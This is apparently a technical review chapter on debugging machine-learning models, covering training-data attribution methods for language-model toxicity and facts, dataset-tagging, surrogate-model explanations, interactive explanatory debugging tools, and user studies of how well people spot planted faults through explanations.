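Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tested whether deleting the training documents that contribute most to toxic output, such as insults and threats, makes a model less toxic. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find those documents, deleted them and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

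One problem was that a document's score combined the scores of all its tokens. A long, harmless article could rank high because of its punctuation and common words, while one insult in an otherwise polite page could go unnoticed. IF-Guide, the method that Coalson and colleagues developed in response, makes several changes:

1. It scores each token separately.
2. It subtracts the token's influence on non-toxic output, which lowers the scores of common words.
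3. It starts with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens, because isolated high scores are often accidental.
4. It marks those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all the tokens in the training data.
5. It trains a new model to predict the unmarked tokens as usual and to avoid predicting the marked ones.

The last step reverses the sign of the loss for marked tokens. If the model lowers the probability of an ordinary token from 0.5 to 0.1, the token's loss rises by 1.61. If the token is marked, the loss falls by 1.61 instead, so training lowers the probability the model gives that token.

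Coalson and colleagues had each model complete each of thousands of prompts 25 times and scored the results with Detoxify, a program that rates text for toxicity. Across four models, the average score of the worst completion fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For a model with a billion parameters, that share dropped from 59% to 6.5%. Deleting every document that Detoxify rated as toxic left it at 36%.

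But the model's perplexity was also higher, at 22.2 instead of 18.7. Applying IF-Guide during later fine-tuning raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 8.3, depending on the model and the measure.

These results are good evidence that IF-Guide reduces toxicity, but weaker evidence that the marked tokens caused the toxicity. Deleting a token shows what happens when a model does not learn from it, but IF-Guide trains the model to avoid it. When Coalson and colleagues shifted the model's internal activity against a direction associated with toxic prompts, nearly every prompt produced toxic text, which suggests that the model had learned to suppress such text. The comparison with deletion also does not show how much the better scores contributed, because IF-Guide changed both which text was selected and how training used it.

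IF-Guide does not require anyone to read the training data, but it still depends on a judgement about what counts as toxic. Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify, a program that mainly recognises explicit abuse, both to choose the toxic examples for IF-Guide and to score the results. When they used a different program to look for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, the billion-parameter model improved by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.4.

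### Tracing one part of a network

Influence estimates can also target a component of a network instead of its output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied attention heads, components that let a language model use earlier parts of a text. One type, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If "Dr Okafor" appears in a text and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

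The researchers replaced the usual test loss with a measure of how well a head does this job, and calculated influence using only that head's weights. They retrained four models of 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when the heads normally develop. In some runs they ignored the most influential texts, up to 10% of the total, and in others they repeated them. The heads developed later when the researchers ignored these texts and earlier when they repeated them. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen texts had almost no effect.

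Many of the influential texts were repetitive files in formats such as XML and LaTeX, and some were meaningless strings like "AczgAczgAczg". An engineer cleaning the data by eye would probably have removed them.

However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether or not the models had learned from those texts. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training texts during the critical period. The texts therefore affected the timing of the heads' formation but were not necessary for it. If a harmful behaviour developed in the same way, deleting its most influential sources might only postpone it.

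Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with one billion and seven billion parameters. Retraining these models would have cost too much, so they looked only at the top texts and judged that the patterns made sense.

### Why averaging hides the evidence

Token scores matter for tracing facts as well as toxicity. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents containing invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could not have learned these facts anywhere else, so the researchers knew which documents were the true sources.

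TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients to save memory, found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the question's format but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

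Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a document states a fact that the model has learned well, so that it predicts the crucial word with a probability of 0.99. The usual loss multiplies that word's gradient by 0.01. An irrelevant name in the same document, with a probability of 0.2, keeps 0.8 of its gradient. The better the model knows the fact, the less the sentence that taught it seems to matter. Averaging over the whole document then buries what is left.

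The researchers therefore used the log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with a simple gradient method, the original version found 1% of the true sources. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both found all of them.

They then tested the methods on a separate set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much its factual accuracy dropped. A bigger drop means the method had found documents the model depended on. Using the log-odds increased the drop for TRAK from 8% to 40%, and making both changes increased the drop for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%. Limiting the average to ten tokens made little difference here, so its benefit may depend on the kind of document. The tests also covered only single-token answers, which are much simpler than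 a paragraph of advice.

Few methods are checked directly by retraining, because retraining takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, since it repeated each removal 50 times to average out chance differences between runs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) retrained small models to check its method on only four generated sentences.

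### Training a model to name its datasets

A developer who wants to know only which dataset to examine can prepare for the question during training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, teach a model to report a source along with its response. They give each dataset a tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary, and train on every question and response in two forms. The ordinary form is unchanged. In the debug form, a special debug token comes before the question, and the dataset's tag comes after the response. Training minimises

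ordinary loss + *β* × debug loss

where *β* sets how much the debug form counts. Users who ask a normal question get a normal response. A developer who adds the debug token gets the response followed by a tag.

The same tags can also be used to suppress one source. Additional training examples place both the debug token and a dataset's tag before the question. The model is trained to refuse if the question came from the tagged dataset and to give the usual response otherwise. After training, a developer can block a dataset without retraining by putting its tag in front of users' questions. In the tests, the models refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others.

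Mo and colleagues tested two models with eight billion parameters on five datasets, which covered invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests, and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The table gives the average share of new questions for which each method identified the right dataset.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
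| Separate classifier with a billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Matching the response's words against training responses | 94.4% | 94.2% |

The last row shows that the task was easy. The datasets differ so much in subject and style that comparing words was almost as accurate as DebugLM. The separate classifier was more accurate than both, but it needs extra memory and an extra step.

Mo and colleagues then turned the questions about medicine and misconceptions into multiple-choice questions with two options, and told the models to reply with a single letter. DebugLM still identified the right dataset most of the time, while the accuracy of the other methods fell sharply, to nearly 0% for the misconceptions. The other methods used only the response, which was now "A" or "B", while DebugLM could also use the question. The researchers take the result as proof that DebugLM has learned where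 its knowledge came from, but a classifier that used the question might have done just as well.

DebugLM got every tag right in a test with 576 newly worded questions about the invented authors, so it does not simply memorise the wording of its training questions, but it could have recognised the subject. A tag shows that a question and its response resemble the material in a dataset, and training rewards the model only for detecting that resemblance. To show that the dataset caused the response, a developer would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the response changed, which Mo and colleagues did not do.

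In the bleach example, DebugLM would probably name the cleaning collection as the source, which would be correct by its own standard. The developer could then block that collection, and the chatbot would refuse to answer questions about cleaning. This would stop the dangerous advice immediately, which may be worthwhile in an emergency, but it would also block all the good advice. DebugLM would never name the forum posts, because they were used in pretraining, before anyone had added tags.

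A developer therefore has to choose the tags before knowing what will go wrong. DebugLM also needs access to the training process and to the origin of every example, so it cannot explain the outputs of a model that has already been trained without it. Tags can be much narrower than a whole dataset. Mo and colleagues had some success with 199 tags for individual authors, but they leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

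DebugLM may also reduce a model's general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model scored 52.1% with DebugLM, compared with 58.6% for the original model. The Qwen model lost only 1.4 points. Some of the loss may come from training on the five datasets, since the original models had not trained on them.

### Contribution, explanation and tested changes

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that claims about training data need different evidence depending on what they assert. Three of their distinctions matter most for debugging:

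| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These texts contributed to the behaviour | An influence estimate for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the texts would help or harm in later training |
| This shared property explains why they contributed | A reading of the texts that considers rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
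| This change to the data fixes the behaviour | A comparison that isolates the change and checks its side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |

They treat two further questions separately: whether an explanation predicts new cases, and how the data shaped the network's internal workings.

The claims do not have to be established in order. Coalson and colleagues fixed much of their models' toxicity without fully explaining it. Matlin and colleagues point out that this result does not show whether the same property of the text would identify harmful tokens in another collection, or whether a cheap classifier would have done as well for the same total cost. The story about Hal, by contrast, has an influence estimate and an appealing explanation but no tested change. A DebugLM tag does not support even the first claim, because it does not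 estimate the effect of any change to the data.

People's judgement matters most when turning a list of texts into an explanation. Suppose an influence method works well and returns 20 forum posts for the bleach response. The posts all discuss mixing cleaning products, but they also come from one website, share a chatty tone and use the word "powerful". Any of these features could have produced the high scores, so an engineer who concludes from the posts that the model learned to mix cleaning products may be wrong. Matlin and colleagues say that a readable label for a group of texts is only a hypothesis.

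The engineer could test the explanation by retraining the model without the posts that recommend mixing products, and comparing it with a model retrained without an equal number of other posts from the same forum. If only the first model stops giving the advice, the result supports the explanation. If both models still give it, the explanation may be wrong, or the influence estimates may have missed posts that contributed to the advice. Matlin and colleagues suggest checking the estimates by retraining small models before rejecting an explanation.

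A person also has to choose what else to test, such as whether the new model still recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

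## Explaining a model to the person who will correct it

An engineer with a list of influential training texts still has to decide what to change. An explanation is useful for debugging if it helps someone choose a correction, such as fixing faulty data, changing a rule that the model follows, or collecting new examples. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats this as a decision problem in which a developer sees the test inputs, the model's predictions and an explanation, then chooses a corrected model. The choice is scored by the corrected model's accuracy on the test labels. By this measure, an explanation has no value if it convinces the developer but doesn't lead to a better model.

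### One failed prediction, two explanations

A feature explanation shows which parts of an input affected the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes variants of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs.

The comment "Thanks, free link" has eight variants if each word can be present or absent. The comment filter gives an average spam probability of 0.82 to the four that contain "free" and 0.45 to the four that do not. If all eight variants count equally, "free" gets a coefficient of 0.37, "link" 0.17 and "thanks" −0.27. A comment of 20 words has over a million variants, so LIME has to sample them, and another sample may give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook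 this uncertainty.

Saliency maps are feature explanations for images. They colour each pixel according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the prediction.

A feature explanation can expose a fault that the test score does not show. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) describes a classifier that labeled online posts as Christian or atheist with 92.4% test accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify other documents.

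The alternative is to show the engineer a group of training examples. Krishnan and Wu describe a model that checks car insurance claims for fraud and misses a fraudulent one. Suppose the claim is for $6,000 and the claimant admits causing the accident.

| | Feature explanation | Training-group explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer sees | The admission of fault and the low amount reduced the fraud score most | The model treats the claim like 5,000 training claims for $10,000 or less with an admission of fault, only five of them labelled fraudulent |
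| Question it raises | Should an admission count as a sign of honesty? | Why are there so few frauds? |
| Possible correction | Remove the feature | Check a sample of the claims and correct their labels |

If the engineer reads some of the 5,000 claims, they may discover that the company pays such claims without investigating them and records them all as honest. Removing the feature would leave the wrong labels in the training data. But if the labels were right and the model had failed to use a suspicious phrase in the description, the feature explanation would probably be more helpful.

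### How PALM finds the group

PALM, the tool that Krishnan and Wu built, finds such groups by imitating the original model with several sub-models and a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The engineer chooses the number of sub-models, *k*, and lists the features that a person can understand. For insurance claims, these might be the make of car, the amount and whether the claimant was at fault, but not the numbers that represent the written description. PALM then works as follows:

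1. It runs the original model on the training data and keeps the predictions. The sub-models learn to imitate these, including the wrong ones, instead of the labels.
2. It creates *k* sub-models with random weights.
3. For each training example, it calculates the probability that each sub-model gives to the original model's prediction.
4. It trains every sub-model on all the examples, but uses those probabilities to decide how much each example counts. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the sub-models settle.
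5. It assigns each example to the sub-model that predicts it best.
6. It trains the decision tree to reproduce these assignments from the readable features alone.

In step 4, the change to sub-model *j* is

*λ* · Σ*i* *w*(*i*, *j*) · ∇log *f*(*ŷi* | *xi*, *θj*)

where *λ* sets the step size, *ŷi* is the original model's prediction for example *xi*, *f* is the probability that the sub-model with weights *θj* gives to it, and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the value of that probability from step 3. Suppose the original model predicts that a claim is honest, and three sub-models give that prediction probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The claim then counts 4.5 times as much in training the first sub-model as in training the third. The random sub-models start out better at different examples by chance, and the weighting reinforces the differences.

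For the insurance data, the finished tree might contain these rules:

- If the amount is over $10,000, use sub-model 1.
- Otherwise, if the claimant was at fault, use sub-model 2.
- Otherwise, use sub-model 3.

The missed claim is for $6,000, so it goes to the second question, and the admission of fault sends it to sub-model 2. The 5,000 training claims that follow the same path are the group in the table. A sub-model can be as complex as the original, so reading it may not help. But the engineer can use the path as a database query to retrieve the claims. Krishnan and Wu also suggest connecting PALM to provenance systems. Here, record-level provenance might trace the 5,000 claims to a payment program that marks every claim it pays as honest.

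### What the tests of PALM measured

Krishnan and Wu tested PALM on two neural networks. One classified 506,244 films as horror or comedy from their titles and descriptions, with 93% accuracy. The other looked for disallowed corporate donations to medical researchers and was 82% accurate.

The PALM paper tested whether the tool had found the training data behind a mistake by flipping a quarter of the labels outside the chosen group, retraining the network, and checking whether the mistaken prediction changed. In 1,000 trials on ten mistakes, the prediction changed at most 1% of the time with PALM's groups, at most 5% with groups chosen by similarity, and about 25% with random groups. The training data outside PALM's group therefore had little effect on the mistake.

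However, a group that contained all the training data would get a perfect score, because no labels would be left to flip. The comparison with nearest neighbours (the most similar training examples) is fair because Krishnan and Wu used groups of equal size. But if PALM divided the film training data into ten equal groups, each would contain about 40,000 films, and the test does not show whether anyone could find a fault among that many.

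With ten sub-models, 70% of the errors on the film data fell in one sub-model's group, and 78% of the errors on donations fell in two, so an engineer could start with those groups. Krishnan and Wu do not report what share of all the films belonged to the one group, so the concentration of film errors may partly reflect that group's size.

PALM took about a third of a second to find the group for a prediction. Even with compressed features, a nearest-neighbour search took 12.34 seconds for films and 6.97 for donations, so PALM was 37 and 22 times as fast. Choosing the nearest of ten clusters was about five times faster than PALM but gave less accurate groups.

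No developers took part in the tests. Krishnan and Wu list the effort of exploring large training sets as an unsolved problem and warn that PALM's assumptions and settings could produce misleading explanations.

### Readable rules or a faithful copy

PALM is a surrogate model, so its rules are useful only if it behaves like the original model. With a single sub-model, PALM could imitate the original almost perfectly, but its only group of training examples would be the whole training set. Adding sub-models makes the groups smaller but usually makes PALM less faithful to the original. With 16 sub-models, PALM still agreed with the original networks on more than 90% of predictions.

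That may not be enough for debugging. The film network was wrong about 7% of the time, so a surrogate that disagreed with it on 8% of films could, in principle, disagree on every mistake. An engineer can guard against this by running both models on the failed input and ignoring the surrogate's explanation if they disagree. Even if they agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways.

The tree is also limited by the readable features. If the network treats claims differently because of a phrase in the description, the tree cannot split on that phrase and has to approximate the division using the amount or the make of car. An image may have no readable features at all unless somebody has recorded facts such as where and when it was taken.

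### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

A user who marks an email as "not spam" corrects the filter's classification but cannot indicate which word caused the mistake. Explanatory debugging also lets the user correct the reason for the classification.

Kulesza and colleagues first tested this in 2010 with AutoCoder, a program that sorted segments of research transcripts into categories. They began by asking nine students how such a program should choose a category. The students often suggested using connections between segments and combinations of words, such as "why does" as a sign that a speaker was seeking information. Trying every possible combination would include many irrelevant ones, so it made sense to let users point out the useful ones.

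Seventy-four people then tried different versions of AutoCoder, all of which showed the words behind a prediction and let users add their own rules. Kulesza and colleagues compared the resulting classifiers with ones that learned only from the same users' corrected labels. The users' rules significantly improved the classifier in only one of the four versions, which also displayed the classifier's confidence and how often it predicted each category. The average improvement in F1 score was 18%, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. A version with more information about the program's logic did not help, nor did one that combined all of this information.

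The displays also influenced users in unintended ways. One participant who saw how often each category occurred reported "an internal drive to want to teach the computer to be equal", and was trying to even out the categories instead of judging the transcripts.

### Sorting hockey from baseball

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out how a program should explain its model to the user who will correct it. The explanations should be true to the model (sound) and omit nothing important (complete), without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation and undo them. The program should never disregard a correction, and users should be able to see the effect of even small ones.

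Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders using naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies together the probabilities of the words in a message. It estimates a word's probability in a folder as

(*p* + *F*) / (total of *p* for all words + total of *F* for all words)

*F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *p* is an extra count, usually 1, that keeps the probability from being zero. EluciDebug shows the probabilities as bars, and the user can change *p* by dragging a bar.

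Suppose the program considers ten words, and each folder contains 40 occurrences of them in total. "Goal" occurs three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, so its probabilities are 4/50 for hockey and 2/50 for baseball, and it doubles the odds of hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar up until *p* is 5, the hockey probability becomes 8/54, and "goal" multiplies the odds by 3.7. EluciDebug increases *p* as more messages arrive so that the correction keeps its effect.

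In the study, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| Average result | Labels only | Full program |
|---|---|---|
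| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 using selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each action in the full program improved the classifier about twice as much as each action in the version that only allowed labelling. But the label-only group produced the best classifier of all once Kulesza and colleagues retrained it on every word in the messages that group had labelled. During the session, that group's program had used only ten words at a time, which seems to have limited its performance. Correcting the model's reasons is therefore most valuable when there are few examples to label, or when labelling them takes a lot of time or money. When users can label 182 messages in half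 an hour, labelling alone may be better.

The 52% better understanding came mostly from questions about words with no obvious connection to a topic. Participants who had used the full program also received a chart of important words with the questionnaire, so part of their advantage may come from the chart. They scored 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, although EluciDebug had shown them this effect with every prediction.

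### From words to hidden features

Explanatory debugging works directly on naive Bayes because the user can see and change each word's probability. A deep network has no single number for a word such as "goal". Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a neural network as a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, and they leave open whether their approach suits other models.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people correct hidden features, the numbers a network calculates just before its final decision, instead of words. It displays each feature as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most. A feature activated by "love my" and "loves his", for example, should not count toward a negative review. People can switch off a faulty feature, which sets its connections to the final layer to zero, and the program then retrains that layer. This improved networks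 trained on biased or unrepresentative data, but each network had only 30 features, and ten people answered each question about them.

Stopping a network from using a wrong reason for its predictions may not be enough, because it can get the same information elsewhere. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied image networks that first score human-readable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and then use the scores to choose a label. Their networks had learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. Six users marked the concepts that had nothing to do with birds.

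In one type of network, removing these concepts reduced accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 25.8% to 13.9%. Ordinary retraining raised that accuracy to only 33.2%, and the retrained network relied on new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo".

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to change how much each training picture counts. It trains a second classifier to distinguish real pairs of concept scores and labels from shuffled pairs. If that classifier gives a picture's pair a probability *η* of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight *η*/(1 − *η*). A waterbird on grass is unusual in the real data, so it might have an *η* of 0.8 and a weight of 4, while a waterbird on a beach might have an *η* of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also pastes or blends unwanted backgrounds into some pictures. Accuracy on the hardest combination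 rose to 51.9%, though it varied widely between sessions.

When a language model rather than users marked the concepts, the figure was 58.3%. The model could replace human judgement here because recognising that a beach is not part of a bird takes only general knowledge. Deciding whether a mark on a scan is irrelevant to a diagnosis would be a harder test.

### Editing rules that stand for a network

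Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, made the surrogate editable. Their program, CoExplain, displays a neural network as a decision tree. When the user changes the tree, CoExplain builds a new network with the same structure. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". Later neurons combine the answers along each path, using max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) for "both *p* and *q*", which is 1 only if both are 1. CoExplain can then train the network on data to improve the user's thresholds or rearrange the rules, penalizing departures from the user's version. It can display the result as a new tree.

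Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 students, who worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They gave the students guideline rules taken from one part of the data and trained the original network on a different part, so that the network's predictions would differ from the students'. One group could only read the network's rules, another could edit rules by hand, and the third used CoExplain.

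| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's own kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The differences in the second row depended strongly on the task, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. The edits seem to have moved the networks away from what they had learned and toward what the researchers had told the students. Whether this repairs a network depends on which kind of data it will receive, which the students had no way to know.

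Students who could edit the rules also predicted the network's decisions much better than those who could only read them. With the explanation in view, students who could edit were right about 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 62% to 77% for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to what students learn by writing rules. But a network that follows someone's own rules is also easier for that person to predict, and the study did not separate the two effects.

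Students accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. One gave up on using a house's age because "the AI kept rejecting" it. The tree matched the network on about 97% of predictions, a higher rate than PALM's, but each task had only four or five features and no tree was more than four levels deep.

### Inspecting a network's parts

All these explanations are meant for someone who wants to correct the data or the model's reasons. If the fault is in the network's design, a developer may need to look inside the network. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) point out in *iNNspector* that LIME and saliency maps give little guidance on changing the design. Their program records a network's structure, weights and internal values during training, and lets developers move between a family tree of related models, the layers of one model, and single neurons.

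A demonstration of iNNspector uses an image-generating network in which one layer should produce both positive and negative values. iNNspector marks the layer's values as unusually lopsided, and a chart shows that none are negative. The developer opens a diagram of the layer and finds a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, left there by mistake. The program flags the lopsided values, but the developer has to know that some should be negative.

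Four people with training in deep learning tried iNNspector on small networks for images of handwritten digits. They completed the first two tasks, which involved comparing and adjusting models, in 22 to 40 minutes. They rated iNNspector as quicker than their usual methods, but Spinner and colleagues did not time them with other tools.

For the task with the stray ReLU, the participants also had the corrected network and had to explain what had changed. They found the difference by comparing the two designs, but did not notice much improvement in the images. The study therefore does not show whether they would have found the fault without the corrected version. The records for 18 of these small networks took up about 70 gigabytes, so developers of larger ones would have to store summaries or recalculate the internal values as needed.

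## How well people find bugs by inspection

Inspection removes a bug only if the tool shows a sign of the bug and the person notices the sign, interprets it correctly and chooses a change that works.

Suppose the comment filter blocks polite comments because the spam in its training data happened to be polite. An explanation might show that "thanks" raised a comment's spam score. The engineer then has to pick out that word, realise that the pattern is a coincidence, and collect more polite ordinary comments. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, inspection would fix only about 41% of bugs. Most studies test one or two of the steps, so a tool can do well in a study and still help few people fix bugs.

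### Whether the explanation shows a sign

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether heat maps (saliency maps and similar feature explanations) revealed them. They compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Planted fault | What the heat maps showed |
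|---|---|
| Every bird in the training data was in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training labels were wrong | Maps for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when its label was correct (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| The network's upper layers had random weights | Maps from several methods hardly changed |
| The network received pictures of clothing but had learned from other kinds of pictures | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

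The maps exposed the background fault most clearly. The network classified pictures of empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. But the highest similarity scores, from 0.78 to 0.98, came from comparing the maps with an ideal map that the researchers had built partly from each method's own output. Against a simpler ideal map that covered the whole background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

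It makes sense that the heat maps did not reveal the wrong labels, because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not which category it supports. A network trained to label a particular dog as a bird may still use the part of the picture that contains the dog. For the clothing pictures, most methods ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders for the two networks, although the maps looked alike. A program comparing the maps' numerical values would have detected a difference that a person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss.

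Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help an engineer who did not know what to look for. They planted faults in models trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each test, they marked one category's training pictures with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the mark to other pictures switched the prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

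The faulty model's heat maps usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. An engineer who happened to look only at untagged X-rays would have seen no sign of the fault in the maps. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur.

The maps also raised false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Maps from a model that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026), which studied watermarks and lightness in images, similarly concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

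Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. When the researchers tested for each mark, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. Influence functions did better with the blur. For a test picture with any of the three marks, the most influential training pictures included more marked ones when the model was faulty than when it wasn't. But the engineer had to choose a marked test picture first. These tools are therefore more useful when the engineer already suspects a particular problem.

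Results are more favourable for sound recordings. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise emotions in speech from recordings with added coughs. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that they would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it, but did not test this with developers. In its example, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a developer would still have to judge how much importance indicated a problem.

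### What people conclude from explanations

As part of their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether 54 people noticed the signs and drew the right conclusion. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

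| Model | Gradient maps | SmoothGrad maps | Integrated-gradients maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the model that relied on the background reported that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, even though its maps showed almost no sign of the fault, because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model with random weights in its top layer and one tested on breeds it had not been trained on.

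Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because dogs are familiar. An engineer who cannot estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray could not check a medical model by its predictions and would depend much more on the explanation.

The 2022 experiment was larger. About half of its 200 participants had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the others nothing. The ratings used the same scale.

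| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which is neutral. But people who saw influential training examples also gave the healthy model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the faulty model below neutral. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the healthy one.

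### Data scientists with a notebook

Data scientists might do better than general users, particularly if they can explore the data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, then planted those problems in a table of 1994 US census records and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000.

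Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then worked through the data in a notebook. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can plot and read each one. The other five used SHAP, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

| Planted problem | Participants who spotted it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real ages of 10% of high earners | 4 |
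| Three different names stood for federal employees | 1 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| The model was to predict today's incomes from 1994 data | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants spotted an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but the scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. The questions also pointed to the affected columns, and the one about the 1994 data nearly revealed the problem by asking whether the model would work on current data. The first four problems in the table are a better test of how well participants read the plots, and they spotted those in only 11 of 44 chances.

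The wrong ages caused an obvious spike in predicted income at 38. One participant noticed it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant treated the spike as a fact about incomes instead of a reason to check the ages. Another ran extra tests on the age column, which agreed with SHAP because they used the same faulty data, and declared that all was good.

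Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, which Kaur and colleagues describe as over-trust. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, and one assumed that SHAP was showing its values "for a reason". But two others largely stopped using the tools because the plots did not explain enough.

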